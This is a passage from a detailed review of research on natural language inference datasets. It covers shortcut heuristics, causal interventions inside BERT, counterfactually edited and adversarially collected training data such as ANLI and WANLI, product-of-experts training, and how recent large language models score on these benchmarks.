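Geiger and colleagues accepted that test scores are weak evidence of how a model reaches its answers. They therefore looked for signs that their fine-tuned BERT was following a particular procedure:

1. Work out whether the noun in the hypothesis is more general or more specific than the noun in the premise.
2. Check whether the sentences contain "not".
3. If they do, reverse the relation. If not, keep it.

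Geiger and colleagues first used probes, which are small classifiers that predict some piece of information from a model's internal state. BERT represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that it updates in each of 12 layers. The probes could predict the relation between the nouns from nearly all the vectors examined. The probes did much worse when the labels were random, so they weren't just memorising examples. But BERT might contain this information without using it to choose a label.

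To test whether BERT used the information, Geiger and colleagues replaced one of its vectors with the corresponding vector from another example. Suppose BERT is processing a negated pair that goes from "trees" to "elms", and they insert a vector from a pair that goes from "pugs" to "dogs". If this vector encodes the relation between the nouns, BERT should now treat the second noun as the more general one and change its answer from entailment to neutral. If the two examples have the same relation, the answer should stay the same.

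They did this about seven million times, once for every combination of two MoNLI examples, using the third-layer vector of the noun in the hypothesis. They then searched for groups of examples in which every swap had the predicted effect. The four largest had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, or 9% of MoNLI in total. If each swap had changed the answer at random, even one group of more than 20 would have been extremely unlikely. This comparison is lenient because vectors for similar nouns probably behave alike.

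This is why the paper's title says that models "partially embed" a theory of entailment and negation. The 9% is a minimum, because Geiger and colleagues fully tested only one of 36 possible vectors and used a quick search that could miss larger groups. But the swaps tested only whether BERT uses the relation between the nouns, not the second step of the procedure. A model that always reversed the relation would respond the same way on negated pairs.

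*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) addressed this gap with a BERT model fine-tuned on both halves of MoNLI. Its method searches for the part of a vector that carries a given piece of information, even when that part is spread over many of the vector's numbers, and swaps only that part instead of the whole vector. It found one part of a ninth-layer vector that behaved like the relation between the nouns and another that behaved like the presence of negation. Swapping these parts had the predicted effect every time.

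On closer inspection, though, the first part split almost perfectly into two smaller parts that identified the two nouns. BERT had apparently stored something like "pug" and "dog" at that point, not the fact that one is a kind of the other. It could still work out the relation in a later layer. So a model can behave exactly as a simple procedure predicts without storing the quantities the procedure uses. The method can also find some patterns that training didn't create, since it could partly control the output of a very large untrained network.

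### Why did these cases go better?

In the successful cases, pretraining had probably supplied the information the models needed. BERT already encoded that a pug is a dog and could tell subjects from objects, so the new examples only had to teach it to use this information. Geiger and colleagues' models did far worse on the same test without pretraining. Numbers may be an exception, as Rozen and colleagues' BERT did not generalise well from one range of numbers to another, perhaps because pretraining had not given it a usable representation of their order. This pattern fits Lovering and colleagues' finding that models need fewer examples to learn to use a feature they can already detect easily.

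The training data also have to contradict simpler rules. When BERT was trained on passives that were all non-entailed, it could treat the passive itself as a sign of non-entailment. Similarly, training data without examples of two negations cancelling gave models no evidence that they do. HELP included inferences in both directions, and RoBERTa learned to handle both on MoNLI.

One of Min and colleagues' own comparisons supports this. They made another set of 405 pairs in which about half swapped the subject and object and the rest involved passives. Some of the passives were valid rewordings, so the training data included changes of word order that preserve meaning. BERT trained on this mixed set was 92% accurate on the entailed overlap pairs, compared with 77% after training on swaps alone, and 64% accurate on the non-entailed ones, compared with 71%. The mixed set therefore gave worse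 results on the non-entailed pairs, which HANS was built to test, but higher accuracy over both labels, at 78% against 74%.

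## Does adding counterfactual or harder examples make models better elsewhere?

HANS-like pairs and negated pairs each address one weakness that researchers had already identified. A more ambitious aim is to repair the whole training set so that models learn fewer shortcuts of any kind, which should raise accuracy on data from other sources. The fair comparison is with a model trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, because almost any extra data helps when the training set is small.

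### Editing a sentence until the label changes

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked Mechanical Turk workers to edit existing SNLI pairs instead of writing new ones. Workers changed either the premise or the hypothesis so that a different label applied, and made no unnecessary changes. Researchers call the result counterfactually augmented data.

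For example, the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall" entails the hypothesis "Students are indoors". A worker changed the hypothesis to "Students are on the soccer field", which contradicts the premise. Another pair had the premise "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair" and the hypothesis "There is an elderly woman in a crowd". A worker replaced "woman" with "person" in the premise, which changed the label from entailment to neutral.

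For each of the other two labels, each original pair received one edited hypothesis and one edited premise. The original hypothesis therefore appears once with each of the three labels, so its wording alone can't determine the label.

Other workers checked the new labels, and Kaushik and colleagues discarded about 9% of the data. This left 1,666 original training pairs and 6,664 edited ones. The table shows BERT's accuracy after training on this set and on ordinary SNLI pairs.

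| Training data | Ordinary test pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,666 ordinary pairs | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| The same pairs plus 6,664 edited ones | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| About 8,300 ordinary pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| About 500,000 ordinary pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Models trained on the augmented set scored 20 points higher on edited premises than models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, and 10 points higher than models trained on all of SNLI. The augmentation also weakened the clues in the hypothesis. A recurrent network given only the hypotheses scored 60.2% on ordinary SNLI pairs after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, but 44.0% after training on the augmented set.

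The same pool of workers, following the same instructions, produced both the edited training pairs and the edited test pairs. Kaushik and colleagues tested models on data from other sources only for sentiment analysis, where the method worked well. BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews after training on 3,400 original and edited film reviews, compared with 80.0% after training on 3,400 original ones.

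### Comparison with ordinary pairs

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran the generalization test that had been missing for NLI. They trained RoBERTa separately on the augmented set, on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 original pairs alone. They then tested the resulting models on MNLI, whose premises come from a much wider range of sources.

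The augmented set gave better results than the 1,700 originals, but no better than ordinary samples of equal size. Results were also similar on most of Naik and colleagues' stress tests. On the negation test, adding more than 6,000 edited pairs to the 1,700 originals made RoBERTa worse. No training set helped with HANS, where accuracy, presumably on the non-entailed pairs, stayed below 3%.

One reason may be a lack of variety. A lightly edited sentence repeats most of the original, so the augmented set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary samples. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that workers take about as long to edit a pair as to write a new one. They see no obvious value in paying for such edits as training data, but still recommend them for test sets.

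### Why the edits helped so little

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, argue that an edit draws a model's attention to the words that changed and away from other words that also matter. In their example, the premise is about a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it, and a worker replaces "eating" with "drinking" to get a contradiction.

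Every other word now appears once with each label, so a simple model trained on these two examples would give weight only to the verb. It would then fail on "The three children near the lady are eating something", where the number is wrong. The word "two" matters to the label, but this training data makes it look as irrelevant as a spurious clue.

Joshi and He show the same effect in a linear model. Suppose there are two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and a valid feature $x$ that averages $+\mu$ in original examples with the first label and $-\mu$ in those with the second. If an edit reverses the label but leaves this feature alone, the signs are the wrong way round in the edited examples. With equal numbers of original and edited examples, the association cancels out:

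$$\mathbb{E}[y\,x]=\tfrac{1}{2}\mu-\tfrac{1}{2}\mu=0$$

This should happen only to spurious features, but it happens to every feature the workers didn't edit. Joshi and He prove that the model can end up worse than one trained without the edits if the edited features carry too little of the information about the label.

To look for this in real data, they sorted Kaushik and colleagues' edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 700 original pairs and 700 edited ones, and the comparison model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The columns show accuracy on test pairs with each type of edit.

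| Training data | Words swapped | Words added | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Words swapped | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words added | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

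Training on examples with swapped or added words improved performance on edits of the same type but often hurt performance on other types. After training on added words, RoBERTa was 14 points worse on negation than after training on ordinary pairs. Training on replaced phrases transferred better, probably because that category is broad and includes many word swaps.

When Joshi and He included more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 pairs, accuracy on MNLI rose. With all types included, the augmented set gave better results than ordinary pairs, but only below about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, ordinary pairs were better, presumably because each new one could add something different, while the workers kept making the same kinds of edit. Trained on the full augmented set, BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI, against 59.7% with ordinary pairs, while RoBERTa scored 70.0%, against 73.8%. A model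 with better pretraining may already be able to learn from the variety in ordinary pairs.

The edits also strengthened two of the best-known clues, the link between negation and contradiction and the link between word overlap and entailment. When workers changed an entailed hypothesis into a contradicted one, "no" was among the words they inserted most often. Hypotheses with negation words were more often contradictions in the augmented set than in the original pairs. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, RoBERTa scored 55.7% after training on the augmented set and 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs. The premise edits had balanced each individual hypothesis, but the workers' habits reappeared in the hypotheses they edited.

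### Edits written by a language model

Larger edits might bring more variety. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite texts more freely while keeping some similarity to the original. Adding these texts to the training data improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new sources, and in some settings helped more than human edits did. But human edits had also worked for sentiment, so this does not show that looser edits would solve the problem in NLI.

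In December 2025, Román Jaimes used GPT-5 mini to make small edits to premises in SNLI. The hypotheses stayed the same, so their wording could not be a clue to the label. For example, one rewritten premise has two boys jumping on a trampoline inside, which contradicts the hypothesis "The boys are outside". Two language models then judged each new pair, and Román Jaimes kept it only if both approved.

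The training data consisted of 14,631 pairs that contained the most predictive phrases, together with their edited versions. Román Jaimes fine-tuned two versions of an ELECTRA-Small model already trained on SNLI. One was fine-tuned only on these pairs. The other was also fine-tuned on an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, randomly resampled for each pass through the data, a method Román Jaimes calls dynamic balanced sampling.

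| Model | Ordinary SNLI | Original and edited pairs | Both versions of a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Original and edited pairs only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| With a changing sample of ordinary pairs | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

The last column is the strictest measure. A model that ignores the premise gives the same answer to both versions of a pair, so it would score zero. Both kinds of fine-tuning raised this score by 17.5 points, but mixing in ordinary pairs reduced the drop on SNLI from 5.3 points to 1.0.

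Part of the loss may have come from the mix of labels. No edited pair is neutral, and only about a sixth of the original and edited pairs combined are neutral, compared with a third of SNLI. A model trained only on these pairs could learn to predict "neutral" too rarely, as may have happened in Gupta and colleagues' experiments with tables. Adding ordinary pairs to the training data would help correct this and help the model retain what it learned earlier.

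The experiment is good evidence that mixing in old data limits forgetting, but it does not show that the improvement carries over to other data. The edited training and test pairs came from the same procedure and used the same kinds of giveaway phrase, and Román Jaimes did not test the model on MNLI or HANS. Kaushik and colleagues' augmented set also gave good results on edited SNLI pairs, but Huang and colleagues found no advantage on MNLI.

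### Examples written to fool a model

Another approach is to collect new examples that current models get wrong. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this over three rounds in *Adversarial NLI*. A worker saw a short passage and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit. The worker then saw the model's prediction and, if it was right, tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later rounds. Other people checked the examples the model got wrong.

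In one example, the passage describes melee weapons as being for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The model labeled the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" as "entailment", although the passage contradicts it.

After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new data, and people tried to fool that model in the next round. The first model was BERT and the later ones were groups of RoBERTa models. The finished dataset, ANLI, has 162,865 training pairs, including many that did not fool the model. The test pairs all fooled the model, and other people confirmed their labels.

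#### Did ANLI help with other tests?

Replacing part of the SNLI and MNLI training data with ANLI raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the first round's development pairs from 48.0% to 73.3%, and by 18 and 9 points on the other two rounds. Accuracy on SNLI and MNLI changed by no more than half a point, so the new data did no harm there, although Nie and colleagues describe the result as an improvement on all the datasets.

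On the stress tests, adding ANLI to RoBERTa's existing training data (SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset converted to NLI) raised its score on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, and on antonyms by 4 to 5 points. Scores on negation and word overlap changed by no more than a point. The numerical gain makes sense, since about a third of the examples in ANLI's first two rounds involved numbers, mostly in dates and ages. Training on examples that fool a model seems to help with the kinds of inference that workers happened to write about, rather than with shortcuts in general.

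#### New clues in place of old ones

ANLI still has clues in its hypotheses, as the next table shows. Random guessing would score 33%.

| RoBERTa model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences, trained on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| Hypothesis only, same training data | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| Hypothesis only, trained on SNLI and MNLI | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% |

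The clues from SNLI and MNLI are useless on ANLI, as one would expect if the opposing models relied on them and workers learned to avoid them. But a hypothesis-only model does much better than chance when ANLI is added to its training data, so ANLI must contain clues of its own. In the second and third rounds, letting the model read the passage added less than three points. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the test. They argue that the training data can't be bad, because a model trained on ANLI alone reached about 86% on MNLI. Difficulty and clues may both be responsible. If the passages are so hard that the model gets little from them, the clues would account for most of its advantage over guessing.

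Nie and colleagues also set aside test pairs written by workers who had contributed nothing to the training data. RoBERTa scored 49.7% on these pairs and 53.7% on the whole test set. They consider the difference negligible, though it is a fifth of RoBERTa's margin over chance.

Another limitation is that the data depend on the model the workers were trying to fool. After training on all the data, XLNet did better than RoBERTa on the second and third rounds, though slightly worse on MNLI. The workers had apparently found weaknesses specific to RoBERTa. The examples also test more than inference. Nie and colleagues counted 58% of a sample as requiring outside knowledge or additional facts, such as that Rwanda is landlocked.

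### Machine-written pairs that people label

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, combined a language model's variety with human judgement. (This is Alisa Liu, not either of the Lius named earlier.) They created their dataset from MNLI in four steps:

1. They trained RoBERTa on MNLI and picked the quarter of the pairs on which its confidence in the correct label varied most during training. For each one, they found four others with the same label that the model represented in a similar way.
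2. They showed each group of five to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and had it write more pairs in the same style.
3. They kept the half of the new pairs on which the trained RoBERTa's predictions had varied most between earlier stages of its training.
4. Two workers labelled each remaining pair and could revise or discard it.

In one MNLI pair, each part has a 5 percent probability of being free of defects, and therefore a 95 percent chance of having one. Given this and similar examples, GPT-3 copied the pattern of reasoning with a different subject, producing "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and "99 percent of the seats were occupied".

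The resulting dataset, WANLI, has 107,885 pairs, of which workers revised only 3.5%. In early trials, workers who revised more extensively often brought back the familiar artefacts. The workers therefore contributed mainly labels, which were needed because GPT-3 often failed to produce the intended relationship, especially contradiction. Only about 15% of the pairs in the dataset are contradictions.

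#### Transfer to other tests

Liu and colleagues trained the larger version of RoBERTa on different datasets and compared its accuracy on eight outside tests. The table shows six of them.

| Test | MNLI | MNLI and ANLI | MNLI and WANLI | WANLI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 78.1% | 77.9% | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Expert-written diagnostic pairs | 68.5% | 66.8% | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 52.7% | 62.4% | 68.4% | 81.4% |
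| What does a pronoun refer to? (Winograd) | 56.1% | 57.1% | 60.1% | 67.3% |
| Natural Questions, converted to NLI | 62.3% | 62.8% | 63.2% | 64.2% |
| Entailment tasks from BIG-Bench | 64.7% | 71.1% | 70.8% | 85.2% |

Models trained on WANLI alone did better on every test than models trained on MNLI, which has about four times as many pairs. Accuracy was 9 points higher on ANLI and 2 points higher on FEVER, the two tests not shown. No other dataset discussed so far improved accuracy so broadly. Adding ANLI to MNLI helped on some tests but made no difference on HANS.

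Combining WANLI with MNLI gave worse results than WANLI alone, which suggests that MNLI's many easy pairs reinforced the shortcuts. Different label proportions are unlikely to explain WANLI's gain on HANS, because models usually fail on HANS by answering "entailment" too often, and WANLI has a slightly larger share of entailed pairs than MNLI.

Liu and colleagues could not afford to test the four steps separately, so it is unclear whether the gains came from the choice of MNLI pairs, the variety of GPT-3's examples, the filter or the human labels. They also used the same version of RoBERTa to select the pairs and evaluate the dataset, so WANLI, like ANLI, may suit that model better than others.

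#### Clues that remain in WANLI

A fastText classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 41.6% on a balanced version of WANLI, compared with 49.6% on the same amount of MNLI data. Chance is 33%, so the classifier's advantage over chance was about half as large on WANLI. WANLI's premises also contain clues to the label, and a classifier that saw only the premises scored 42.9%. MNLI's premises can't contain such clues, because each is paired with one hypothesis for each label.

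Some single words still predict the label. Apart from "no" and "not", most of these words differ from the predictive words in MNLI, and some, such as "second" and "was", have no obvious connection to any label. Liu and colleagues suspect that these correlations reflect patterns in GPT-3's writing or differences between the prompts for each label.

#### What if nobody filters or labels the data?

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested a simpler procedure. They fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as a generator, to write pairs like those in MNLI, and another as a classifier, to label them. The generator was supposed to write each pair to fit a given label, but nobody checked whether the label was right. They expected further training on these pairs to raise the classifier's accuracy on MNLI but lower it on HANS, because the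 generator would exaggerate the link between overlap and entailment.

This pattern was clear in only one of six experiments, which differed in how much of MNLI the classifier had already been trained on. But in most cases, adding real MNLI pairs helped performance on HANS more, or at least hurt it less, than adding the same number of generated pairs. Generated data therefore did not generally cause the harm that had been feared, but they did not solve the problem either.

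The generated pairs help to explain this. Complete word overlap was more than twice as common among generated entailments as among real ones (3.9% versus 1.6%). But it was also about twice as common under the other two labels, so it was hardly a more reliable sign of entailment. By Zhang and Pavlick's count, 92% of the generated pairs with complete overlap were entailments, compared with 90% of the real ones.

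As a check, they also selected generated pairs so that every entailment had complete overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs then fell towards zero. Biased synthetic data can therefore make models rely more on the shortcut, but imitating MNLI at random did not bias the data that much. WANLI, which gave better results, also used a language model to imitate MNLI, but its creators chose which pairs to imitate and paid people to label the generated ones.

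### Changing the training objective

It is also possible to leave the data alone and change how the model learns from them. Product-of-experts training, which helped BERT on HANS, does this by pairing the model with a simple classifier built on suspected clues. During training, the program multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

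$$p_{\text{combined}}(y)\propto p_{\text{main}}(y)\times p_{\text{simple}}(y)$$

Suppose there are two labels, and the simple classifier gives a pair with high overlap a 90% probability of entailment. If the correct label is entailment, the combined prediction is already 90% right when the main model gives each label 50%, so the main model has little to learn from the pair. If the correct label is "not entailed", the main model has to give that label a probability of 90% to bring the combined prediction to 50%. Exceptions to the shortcut therefore have a much greater influence on training. The researchers then use the main model alone.

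*UNMASK*, from August 2026, compares this method with several others. A language model proposed patterns in MNLI as short programs that a computer could check. The researchers kept ten patterns that reliably predicted a label, including three versions of word overlap. They tested whether removing a pattern from a pair changed the model's prediction, and found that BERT relied on nine of the ten and RoBERTa on six. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy on HANS over three training runs.

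| Test pairs | BERT, ordinary training | BERT, product of experts | RoBERTa, ordinary training | RoBERTa, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, not entailed | 9.5% ± 9.8 | 54.3% ± 18.9 | 80.5% ± 5.5 | 88.4% ± 2.9 |
| Subsequence, not entailed | 1.4% ± 1.2 | 15.3% ± 2.7 | 30.2% ± 6.7 | 36.4% ± 5.1 |
| Constituent, not entailed | 5.3% ± 0.9 | 29.0% ± 1.9 | 40.7% ± 4.4 | 52.0% ± 4.4 |
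| All of HANS | 52.4% ± 1.7 | 63.8% ± 4.1 | 74.5% ± 1.4 | 78.0% ± 1.1 |

BERT's 45-point gain on the overlap pairs is large, but its size is very uncertain because the spread was 18.9 points over only three runs. The smaller gains on the other two heuristics varied much less. The averages imply that BERT's accuracy on entailed pairs fell only from about 99% to 95%, so it did not simply reject more hypotheses. BERT was trained without HANS examples, so it can't have learned the templates. However, the simple classifier used word overlap, the clue that HANS was built to test.

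The benefits outside HANS were limited. BERT's accuracy on neutral MNLI pairs with a negation, the hardest group in the breakdown, rose from 62% to 71%, but the group had only 87 pairs. Accuracy on SNLI, which neither model had seen in training, stayed at about 80% for BERT and 84% for RoBERTa. SNLI has many of the same clues as MNLI, so a model gains little accuracy there when it stops using them.

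The details of the method affect the results. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* uses the same name for a procedure that gives training pairs less weight when a hypothesis-only model is confident. Accuracy on SNLI fell by only 0.2 points, but agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell only slightly too, from 49.9% to 45.0%. The weights depend on how confident that model is, whether or not it is right, so they also reduce the influence of the exceptions that would teach the main model to ignore the clue. The weights that Zhang and colleagues gave to SNLI's training pairs increased the influence of these exceptions, because they depended on the probability of the correct label.

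RoBERTa with ordinary training scored 80.5% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, far higher than BERT with product of experts. The two models are about the same size and trained on the same MNLI examples, so better pretraining helped more with this shortcut than product of experts did.

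## Do large language models still have the problem?

Large language models have had far more pretraining than BERT or RoBERTa and can do NLI from a prompt, without fine-tuning on SNLI or MNLI. But they have their own shortcuts, and fine-tuning them on these datasets can make them worse at inference on other data.

### What fine-tuning on SNLI does

Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, fine-tuned three commercial models on 10,000 SNLI pairs and tested them on 11 datasets from other sources. For GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, they also measured accuracy before fine-tuning, with three worked examples in the prompt.

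| Test set | GPT-4o-mini before | GPT-4o-mini after | Gemini before | Gemini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.0% | 92.5% | 82.4% | 92.6% |
| **Average of the "hard" sets** | 64.8% | 59.6% | 76.9% | 65.9% |
| ANLI, round 1 | 77.0% | 66.0% | 79.7% | 72.7% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 63.9% | 58.1% | 71.5% | 64.1% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 58.3% | 55.4% | 67.1% | 61.5% |
| COPA-NLI (likely causes and effects) | 63.6% | 56.2% | 92.3% | 75.8% |
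| INLI, implied entailments | 60.8% | 61.4% | 85.1% | 58.8% |
| WANLI | 64.9% | 60.6% | 65.4% | 62.6% |
| **Average of the other sets** | 83.0% | 79.6% | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| MNLI, matched | 84.6% | 86.9% | 83.2% | 88.3% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 85.1% | 87.2% | 82.5% | 88.5% |
| FEVER | 73.5% | 71.2% | 72.9% | 71.6% |
| SciTail | 84.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 73.4% |
| INLI, remaining pairs | 87.3% | 80.2% | 84.6% | 85.1% |

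Both models improved on SNLI and MNLI, where crowd workers wrote the hypotheses under similar instructions, and mostly got worse on the other datasets. They seem to have learned a lot about how that kind of dataset is written and labelled. Some of the decline may reflect a change in the standard the models apply rather than a loss of ability. SNLI's neutral hypotheses add plausible details to the premise, so a model trained on them may start to label as neutral anything the premise doesn't state outright. That could explain Gemini's 26-point drop on implied entailments.

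Another weakness of the comparison is that the models wrote out their reasoning before fine-tuning, but afterwards presumably gave a label straight away. Some of the loss may come from skipping the reasoning, and testing the original models without it would show how much.

More SNLI data did not help. GPT-4o-mini's average on the hard sets was 59.7% after 5,000 examples and 59.6% after 20,000, so the drop happened within the first 5,000. Its accuracy on SciTail kept falling, from 76.5% after 5,000 examples to 69.7% after 20,000. Fine-tuning on 10,000 MNLI pairs instead did not reduce accuracy on SciTail, which was 85.6%, but it lowered the hard-set average further, to 56.8%. The MNLI-trained model scored 50.1% on COPA-NLI, about the same as guessing.

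#### Which sets count as hard?

Stacey and colleagues called a set hard if GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it. They evidently used the score after fine-tuning, because they counted ANLI's first round as hard, and the model scored 77.0% on it before fine-tuning and 66.0% afterwards. This rule tends to put the sets where scores fell most into the hard group, which exaggerates that group's average loss. If they had used the score before fine-tuning, ANLI's first round would not have counted as hard, and GPT-4o-mini's average loss on hard sets would have been 4.0 points instead of 5.1.

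Fine-tuning lowered the average score over all 11 sets from 73.1% to 68.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 77.9% to 72.9% for Gemini. This average doesn't depend on which sets are classed as hard. It is less clear that fine-tuning hurts performance on hard sets in particular. COPA-NLI and the implied entailments account for about two thirds of Gemini's loss in the hard group, but they were not very hard for Gemini, which originally scored 92.3% and 85.1% on them.

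#### Comparison with BERT's relatives

Even after fine-tuning, the large language models did better on data outside SNLI than encoders, the family that includes BERT, RoBERTa and the later DeBERTa.

| Model | SNLI pairs in training | SNLI | Hard sets | Other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | about 550,000 | 92.6% | 42.6% | 76.9% |
| DeBERTa-large | about 550,000 | 93.1% | 48.4% | 79.5% |
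| Command R | 10,000 | 91.1% | 59.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10,000 | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10,000 | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |

All five are nearly equal on SNLI, so their SNLI scores don't show how much they differ on other datasets. The definition of "hard" can't explain GPT-4o-mini's advantage, because it selects sets on which GPT-4o-mini did badly. Including ANLI does favour GPT-4o-mini, however, because workers wrote ANLI's test pairs to fool BERT and RoBERTa, and its three rounds make up half of the hard group. DeBERTa-large was 13 to 18 points behind GPT-4o-mini on those rounds but a point ahead on WANLI. The encoders also had over fifty times as much SNLI training, so the table compares two ways of building an NLI model and does not isolate the effect of the model itself.

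#### Choosing harder training examples

Stacey and colleagues then replaced 15% of GPT-4o-mini's training pairs with harder ones, keeping the total at 10,000. Their best method for choosing existing SNLI pairs picked those for which the fine-tuned model was least certain of the label, as measured by entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{y}p(y)\log p(y)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability the model gives to label $y$. The entropy is zero when one label has probability 1, and highest when all three are equally likely. Adding the uncertain pairs raised the average on the hard sets from 59.6% to 61.1% over five training runs. With 20 runs, the gain was 0.9 points and statistically significant.

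Adding pairs the model had got wrong did not help, probably because many of their labels were bad. One of the researchers checked 50 of these pairs and disagreed with 54% of the labels, compared with 24% for the uncertain pairs and 4% for ordinary SNLI pairs.

They also had language models write new pairs. Short, simple pairs did not help on the hard sets, but they raised GPT-4o-mini's average on the other sets from 79.6% to 83.3%, slightly above its level before fine-tuning. Pairs with longer premises and more complicated relationships raised the average on the hard sets to 60.9% for GPT-4o-mini and from 65.9% to 68.7% for Gemini, but lowered it for Command R. No method brought GPT-4o-mini or Gemini back to its original average on the hard sets.

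#### Old challenge sets that remain hard

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Ashim Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters. (A different Gupta tested RoBERTa on tables.) For each challenge set, they report the best score among models that were at least 85% accurate on the corresponding ordinary test.

| Challenge set | Best accuracy |
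|---|---|
| ANLI, rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 66.0%, 53.5%, 49.6% |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9% |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3% |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2% |
| Hard pairs from MNLI, matched | 88.4% |
| Hard pairs from SNLI | 85.5% |
| Counterfactually edited SNLI pairs | 82.9% |

The best models had nearly solved the lexical overlap part of HANS, which BERT had failed. The other two parts were still difficult, judged against the 50% that a model would get by always answering "entailment". MNLI's Hard pairs were no longer much harder than the ordinary test, as the best model scored only 3 points lower on them.

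Better training data helped here too. When Gupta and colleagues trained the 11-billion-parameter model T5-11B on WANLI, they found no serious drop on any part of HANS or on SNLI's Hard and edited pairs. But its accuracy on WANLI's own test was only 78.3%, which left less room for a drop.

### Models that only get a prompt

*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on SNLI, MNLI, HANS and ANLI. Accuracy was poor when the prompt contained no examples, improved greatly with one, and levelled off at around ten. These were base models, not trained to follow instructions, so without examples they may have failed to identify the task. Even the best model stayed below 70% on ANLI's third round.

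*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) gives more recent scores for eight language models, tested in November 2026 without examples in the prompt. The table shows six of them. The ANLI scores are averages over the three rounds, which are easier on average than the third round alone.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% |
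| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 77.9% |

Of these six models, Grok 4.7 is the only one that reasons before answering. It scored highest on ANLI and lowest on MNLI, though it was tested on only 400 pairs per task. Its MNLI score is 12 points below BERT's in 2019. It is unlikely to be worse at inference than BERT, because it scored 98.2% on new pairs written in MNLI's style. The researchers kept only the pairs for which people agreed with the intended label.

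The more likely reason is that many MNLI labels are debatable. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B had supposedly got wrong, and found room for interpretation in all of them. In one, the premise is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's", and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like working on Liddy's campaign the best. MNLI labels the pair neutral, but Llama answered entailment, as did 66 out of 100 people. Fine-tuning can teach a model how such cases are usually labeled in MNLI, but a model that is only prompted doesn't get that training.

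These scores do not cover the strongest models of late 2026. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested no models from Anthropic or Google, and OpenAI's GPT-4o dates from 2024. They also did not use HANS, and the HANS results from Gupta and colleagues and from Madaan and colleagues are for models from 2024 or earlier. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, concludes that language models' performance on NLI declines quickly outside their training data, but the evidence comes from experiments with BERT and its relatives, Llama 2 and an early Mistral model.

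#### Do they use the old clues?

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all the nouns from both sentences and asked the models for a label anyway. "The man isn't playing a guitar", for instance, would become "The isn't playing a". A person could hardly judge such a pair, but the word "not" is still there as a clue. They then calculated how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

$$R=100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{pert}}-c}{s_{\text{clean}}-c}$$

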